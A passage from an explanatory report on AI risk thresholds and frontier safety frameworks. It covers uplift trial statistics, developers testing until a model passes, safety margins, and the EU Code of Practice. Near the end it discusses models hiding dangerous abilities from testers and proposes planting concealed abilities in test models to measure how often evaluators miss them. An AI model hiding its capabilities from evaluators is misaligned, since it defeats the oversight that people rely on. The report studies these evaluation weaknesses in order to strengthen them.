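The last row shows how much harder the test is for a model that helps a little but is still under the limit. The sample size also depends on the baseline, because results vary most when about half the people succeed. A 5-point limit on the cell culture task would require about 1,550 people per group even if AI had no effect. For a 25-point limit on the core sequence, the formula gives about 15 per group, but it isn't reliable for such a small trial.

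In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it occupied four people for more than a year. A trial with 700 people would cost nearly $9 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, but it would probably cost less because most of the costs are fixed. The researcher describes a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a trial, as a greater obstacle than money.

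The length of the trial is another obstacle. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues gave participants access to some of them, so the result applies to a changing mix of models. A developer who needed a result for one model would have to restrict the AI group to it, and might have replaced that model before the trial finished.

### Testing until the model passes

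Raman and colleagues advise enlarging the sample when the interval overlaps the threshold. This makes sense for the 5-point limit, since the interval of −9.9 to 6.9 is consistent with both a safe and an intolerable uplift. But they do not specify how to analyse the larger sample, so a careless developer could follow their advice by adding participants until the model passed.

Suppose a model's true uplift is exactly at the limit. A single test with a two-sided 95 percent interval would pass it about 2.5 percent of the time. Now suppose the developer adds participants in equal batches, recalculates the ordinary interval after each batch, and stops as soon as the upper end is below the limit. The chance of a wrong pass rises to about 7 percent with up to five batches and 10 percent with up to ten. If the developer could keep adding batches indefinitely, the model would eventually pass.

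The error comes from the stopping rule, not the added data. The developer stops after a lucky run of results but continues after an unlucky one.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends, and they solve it by planning the checks in advance and using a wider interval at each one. The statistician Stuart Pocock published a method in 1977 that replaces 1.96 with 2.41 at every check when five equally spaced checks are planned. This keeps the total chance of a wrong pass at about 2.5 percent. A later method by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming uses a multiplier that falls from 4.56 at the first of five checks to 2.04 at the last. It raises the maximum sample by only about 3 percent, so the 350 people per group would become roughly 360.

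Suppose Hong and colleagues had planned two looks at the data, and a second batch of 153 people had produced the same results as the first. The ordinary 95 percent interval for the combined data would end at 4.2 points. Using Pocock's multiplier for two looks, 2.18, would raise the upper end to 4.9, so the models would still narrowly pass the 5-point limit.

If a developer tests once at the 2.5 percent level and then makes an unplanned second test at the same level, the total chance of a wrong pass can be as high as 5 percent. The developer can't fully correct this afterwards, but could have avoided it by splitting the 2.5 percent between the two tests before running the first. A developer that doesn't know how many tests it will need can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are wider than ordinary ones but together keep their stated coverage however often someone checks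 them.

Some Bayesian statisticians would object that none of this is necessary for a credible interval. Given the same prior and the same data, the developer's reason for stopping doesn't change the probability that the model is over the limit. This is correct, but it depends on the prior being reasonable. A regulator who doubts the developer's prior, or who wants to know how often intolerable models will pass, still has a reason to require a fixed stopping rule.

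### From completed tasks to harm

The trial used the best models available in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because better tools or more practice with AI might have made the same models more useful. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

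A study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 6.9. It involved two small groups, 10 people without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. These results would fail both tests under a ratio limit of 3, whereas the laboratory results pass both. Answering biology questions is much easier to assist through text than handling cells, so a threshold needs to specify which of the two it covers.

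Even a perfect estimate of task completion would not be an estimate of harm, because the trial left out work that a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to connect the two in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute covered 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster expected 12 percent of people to complete the core sequence without AI and 27 percent with it. The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak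 in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 5 percent succeeded without AI and 25 percent with it. Their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, that increase would mean 400 more expected deaths in one year. These estimates are opinions, and the median may be well below the mean because some forecasters gave much higher figures. The trial's uplift of 20 points would be below the 25-point threshold, so a regulator who found 400 expected deaths intolerable would need a lower threshold.

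## What developers and regulators do when the estimate is uncertain

A regulator who lowers an uplift limit because of the deaths it would allow is deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues advised AI companies to do this deliberately. A company would first define how much risk it could accept, then use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

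When companies rate a model's capabilities, their practice resembles an upper-bound test, because several of them treat a model as dangerous unless they can show that it isn't. But they give no confidence level, and they judge much more loosely whether their safeguards are good enough.

### Deriving a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Since nobody can model every path to harm, they advise starting with a few important scenarios.

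Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most $20 million a year to the expected damage from one kind of cyber-attack. Each successful attack costs $1 million, and criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. The model may then raise their chance of success by at most

$20 million / (1,000 × $1 million) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points, which becomes the capability threshold.

Suppose the company doesn't know the number of attempts, and thinks 500, 1,000 and 3,000 are equally likely. The mean is 1,500, which gives a threshold of 1.3 points. If the company wants to stay under the limit even with 3,000 attempts, the threshold is 0.67 points. A model with an uplift of 1 point would be below the first threshold and above the second. The company still has to choose between the mean and the upper end when it sets the threshold, and anyone who sees only the published threshold can't tell which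 one it used.

The company would then decide mainly by the capability threshold, but Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to keep some direct influence. If the estimate exceeds the limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators. They also allow a company to keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient if it has good reasons to distrust the risk estimate, though a company would probably find such reasons more easily when the estimate was inconvenient.

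One paper, written when three companies had published policies with capability thresholds, found that these companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict.

Far more companies have published policies since then, and quantitative risk models such as SaferAI's now exist. But Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to rely more on risk thresholds only once estimates became more reliable, and SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 survey of open problems still includes how to determine acceptable risk.

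### What the company frameworks specify

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed review of these policies. It scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

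None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Several described the severity of the harm they wanted to prevent, in more or less detail:

| Company | Harm described in the framework | What a numerical tolerance would still need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | An acceptable probability |
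| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of misuse | An acceptable probability, and a limit for loss of control |
| Meta | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | An amount of damage and an acceptable probability |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of severe harm and an acceptable probability |

Nobody can apply either the expected-value test or the upper-bound test to harm without a limit on how likely that harm may acceptably be. OpenAI's framework does not set one, so if OpenAI estimated that a model had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing thousands of people, the framework would not show whether that was acceptable.

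Numbers are more common in capability thresholds, although still rare. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes one. It covers a model that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or five times as fast, and keep this up for several months. If OpenAI's best estimate were that a model made progress four times as fast, with a range from 2.5 to 7, the model would be below the threshold on the best estimate but above it at the upper end of the range. OpenAI would need a further rule to decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

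Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so a company could be doing better calculations in private. The percentage scores involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. However, the finding about probabilities hardly depends on the scoring, because anyone can check the documents and see that the numbers are missing.

Companies can also change the limit. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had reserved the right to consider how much their models added to the risk competitors were already causing. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another company released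 a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. If every company did this, the least careful one would in effect set the limit for all of them, even if each measured its own risk well.

The review covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

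### "Cannot rule out"

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it again applied the High level as a precaution, to the cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

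In these decisions, as in the upper-bound test, the burden of proof is on the company to show that a model is under the threshold. A company using its best estimate could have given any of these models the lower rating if it thought the model was probably under the threshold.

A requirement to rule out that a model is over the threshold must also state a confidence level. If a company's experts think there is an 8 percent chance that a model is over the threshold, the company can rule this out at the 90 percent level but not at the 95 percent level. If the company required complete certainty, every model would count as dangerous, because no finite number of tests can reduce the chance to zero.

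Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise this problem when they criticize Google DeepMind's framework in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote the paper for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They write that if "cannot rule out" refers to "some specific confidence level", the company could easily clarify this.

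A single confidence level might not suit every decision. Suppose that failing to protect people from a dangerous model would cause a loss of 99 units, and putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one would cause a loss of 1 unit. If these losses are fixed, a company should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 1/100, or 1 percent. If an unnecessary halt to development would cause a loss of 11 units, the company should halt only when the chance is above 11/110, or 10 percent. At 5 percent, it should therefore add safeguards but continue development. "Cannot rule out" could reasonably mean different things at OpenAI's High level, where the usual response is to add safeguards, and at its Critical level, where the framework commits the company to halting further development.

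In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. The possibility that the model had crossed the threshold was therefore enough to change what OpenAI did. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company put the model at the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

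The decision whether to release the model depended on its safeguards as well as the Critical rating. Numbers are scarcest for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no company that gave a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a success rate below 1 percent for attempts to get around them. Without a target, outsiders can't tell how many dangerous requests a company is prepared to let through.

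A company can therefore be very cautious about a model's capabilities but rely on a rough guess about how well its safeguards work. The Seoul commitments concern the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so a precautionary capability rating covers only part of what the companies promised.

Companies sometimes conclude that a model is under a threshold. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two findings are compatible, because helping a capable group with known methods is easier than helping it invent a weapon. But the second finding would mean something very different if Anthropic was 60 percent sure of it than if it was 99 percent sure.

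Once a company has decided to treat its models as High as a precaution, it also has less reason to pay for an expensive trial to find out whether they are. It may then know little about how far its models are over the threshold, or how close they are to the next one. An upper-bound test with a stated interval would provide this information, since the company would have to publish its estimate as well as the rating.

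### Safety margins

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the level at which a company acts and the level it considers intolerable. Raman and colleagues left such a gap below the severe level when they chose their 25-point limit. They want a larger one for models whose weights the developer will publish, because people can retrain these models. They suggest that if the dangerous level for a closed model is that of a human expert, an open model should stay below about half that level. They also recommend setting some thresholds without taking a model's safeguards into account, since people can often get around or remove them.

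A margin can serve the same purpose as an upper bound, but only if it is the right size. Suppose a company considers an uplift of 25 percentage points intolerable and acts when its best estimate reaches 15, which leaves a margin of 10 points.

In a trial with a standard error of 3.25 points, the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval is 6.4 points above the estimate. An upper-bound test against the limit of 25 would pass any estimate below 18.6, so the company's limit of 15, which leaves a fixed margin of 10 points, is stricter than the test. In a smaller trial with a standard error of 8 points, the upper end is 15.7 points above the estimate, and the test would pass only estimates below 9.3. An estimate of 12 would then be under the company's limit even though the interval would extend to 27.7, so the fixed margin is too small for the smaller trial.

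Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, address this by recommending buffers that depend on the possible measurement error. If the error is small, the buffer can be small as well. They also want larger buffers at higher levels of risk, and a higher burden of proof for anyone who wants to shrink them. In statistical terms, this amounts to an upper-bound test with a confidence level that rises with the danger. With a standard error of 5 points, the buffer would be:

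| One-sided confidence level | Buffer in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 6.4 |
| 95 percent | 8.2 |
| 99 percent | 11.6 |

Margins can also cover errors that the interval leaves out. If better prompts and tools might add 5 points to the measured uplift, a company could add 5 points to the upper end of the interval. An estimate of 12 with a standard error of 3.25 would then give 12 + 6.4 + 5 = 23.4, which is still below 25. A company that used a single margin of 10 points for both kinds of error would need to check that it covered their total.

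Another reason for a margin is that models can become more capable between tests. Google DeepMind's framework uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold meant to show when a model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 70, scores could rise by up to 15 points between rounds, and a test could understate the score by 5 points. The alert threshold should then be at most 70 − 15 − 5 = 50.

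It is hard to know in advance how much a model's abilities will grow between tests. Naver, a South Korean technology company, plans to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows whether an increase of 1.5 times could produce a sudden jump in a dangerous ability. More frequent tests reduce the margin a company needs, but they don't rule out a jump larger than any it has seen.

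### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

European law comes closest to requiring such a margin. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to fulfil them, though companies may use other suitable methods to show that they comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview states that the European Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

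According to the text reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a company that signs the Code must adopt a safety framework to ensure that the systemic risks from its models "are acceptable". It must define measurable tiers of risk, or other criteria where tiers aren't suitable. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and may also refer to estimates of risk. The Code therefore makes capability thresholds the default, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, but doesn't require a company to derive them from a numerical limit on harm.

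When the company applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". In choosing the margin, it has to consider that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the testers may have missed some of its abilities, and that people may get around its safeguards. A confidence interval leaves out most of these sources of error.

The Code gives no figure, so each company sets its own safety margin. The company has to justify its criteria and supply its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions. But one company might leave 2 percentage points and another 10, and both could argue that their margins were appropriate. METR's (2025) model framework, based partly on the Code, also lists "appropriate safety margins" but leaves the number to the company.

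The Code suggests one way to find it, because the company must also take account of how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Suppose a company had tested ten earlier models, and outside researchers later showed that it had understated their scores by between 1 and 9 points. A margin of 9 points would have covered all ten errors. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all eleven, there is a 1 in 11 chance that it will be larger than 9 points, so the margin would have a confidence level of roughly 91 percent. This calculation assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, and it depends on outside researchers having tried to find the abilities that the company missed.

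The Code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can express the result in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely", so a company could comply without producing a mean or an upper bound.

Elsewhere, the Code uses stricter language. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. This puts the burden of proof on a company that wants to use simpler methods. "Conclusively" sounds stronger than 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

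California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague threshold is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law could discourage companies from stating a confidence level unless regulators also require one.

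### Tiers of expected harm

Caputo and colleagues wrote their memo after the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with the company specifying safeguards for each tier in advance. This would be closer to an expected-value test than current practice.

One hypothetical example does not simply multiply probability by severity. In it, society might accept an 85 percent chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95 percent chance, and a 1 percent chance of a serious harm but not a 5 percent chance.

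They prefer numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible, and think cybersecurity is a good place to start. Organisations already record many attacks, which provides a baseline, and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones. An early rise in minor attacks would show whether the estimates were roughly right. They are less optimistic about modelling loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary enormously, or damage to fundamental rights, which is hard to quantify.

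For risks with "unacceptably large error bars", the memo proposes using scenarios. Analysts would describe a set of representative disasters, then assign each full disaster to the highest tier and partial versions to lower tiers. Where even scenarios are impossible, companies would use capability thresholds.

This is a sensible way to avoid false precision, but the memo doesn't specify when an error bar is too wide. Width alone is a poor guide, because analysts can still use a very wide estimate if its entire range lies below the limit.

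The most uncertain risks may also be the most serious, and a scenario doesn't indicate how likely the disaster it describes is. If analysts replaced every very wide estimate with a scenario, the most serious risks might be the only ones without a numerical limit. Analysts could reduce this problem by reporting the wide range, especially its upper end, alongside the scenario.

The memo also considers the combined risk from all companies. If five companies each released a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a particular disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. Each model might be in an acceptable tier even if the total risk was not. Only a regulator, or some other body that sees every company's estimates, could apply a limit to the total.

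### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman and colleagues think the problem goes deeper than an unstated confidence level. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or provided for putting probabilities on anything. (Most of these were early-2025 versions, and OpenAI's dated from 2023, so some details are out of date. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in the later ones.)

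Their central argument is that a company accepts some amount of risk whenever it develops or releases a model, whether or not it states the amount. They want companies to estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect it, or fail to protect against it. These chances add up quickly. If each step independently has a 5 percent chance of failure, the chance that at least one of them fails is

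1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

or about 14 percent. A company that described each step as very reliable might not notice this total.

They also argue that companies treat a test result as an upper limit on what a model can do, when it is closer to a lower limit. A model might even hide an ability from its testers. They illustrate the problem by adding missing qualifications to the companies' sentences. For example, where Google DeepMind refers to models that pose severe risks, they change this to models that the company assesses as posing such risks.

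The criticism is strongest for risks that companies leave out because they don't understand them. In its framework, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous, but left it out of its commitments because it was not yet well enough understood. Under an upper-bound test, poor understanding widens the interval and makes a model more likely to fail. Here it made failure less likely by removing the risk from the test. Collman and colleagues would accept an argument that the chance of catastrophe from highly persuasive AI was below some stated figure, but they don't accept ignorance as a reason for leaving the risk out.

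The precautionary ratings show that companies can act on doubt about a capability they have listed, but they do not resolve this objection because they provide no protection against capabilities that nobody has listed. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a score of 10 percent or less for finding previously unknown kinds of risk.

The best reply is that a numerical risk estimate can make matters worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use the uncertainty in risk estimation to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". A company that now has to explain why it thinks a model is safe could instead publish a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, compare it with a limit of 1 percent, and give no further explanation. If experts could defend any figure from 0.01 to 10 percent, the result would depend mainly on which expert the company asked. Capability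 thresholds are at least based on something that testers can measure.

Collman and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say critics would certainly dispute the companies' numbers, and that this is largely the point of publishing them. A false figure of 0.1 percent is easier to challenge than a statement that the risk is acceptable. But a challenge changes the decision only if someone has the power to act on it, so they also suggest disclosing the figures privately to auditors and regulators who could halt the work.

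The reply is a convincing reason not to let one number decide whether to release a model, but a much weaker reason to publish no probabilities at all, because the company could give the whole range of 0.01 to 10 percent and explain the disagreement. Collman and colleagues themselves say that a good assessment should show high uncertainty where understanding is poor. They also believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with current knowledge, but their case for stating the risk doesn't depend on that belief.

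Some of the figures developers and regulators ask for, such as how often testers miss a dangerous ability, are easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. A company could secretly train 20 models to have a dangerous ability, and some of them to hide it, then see how many its testers caught. If they missed 2, the estimated miss rate would be 10 percent, with a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of about 28 percent. The true rate for a new model could be even higher than that bound, since the company can plant only the abilities it has thought of.
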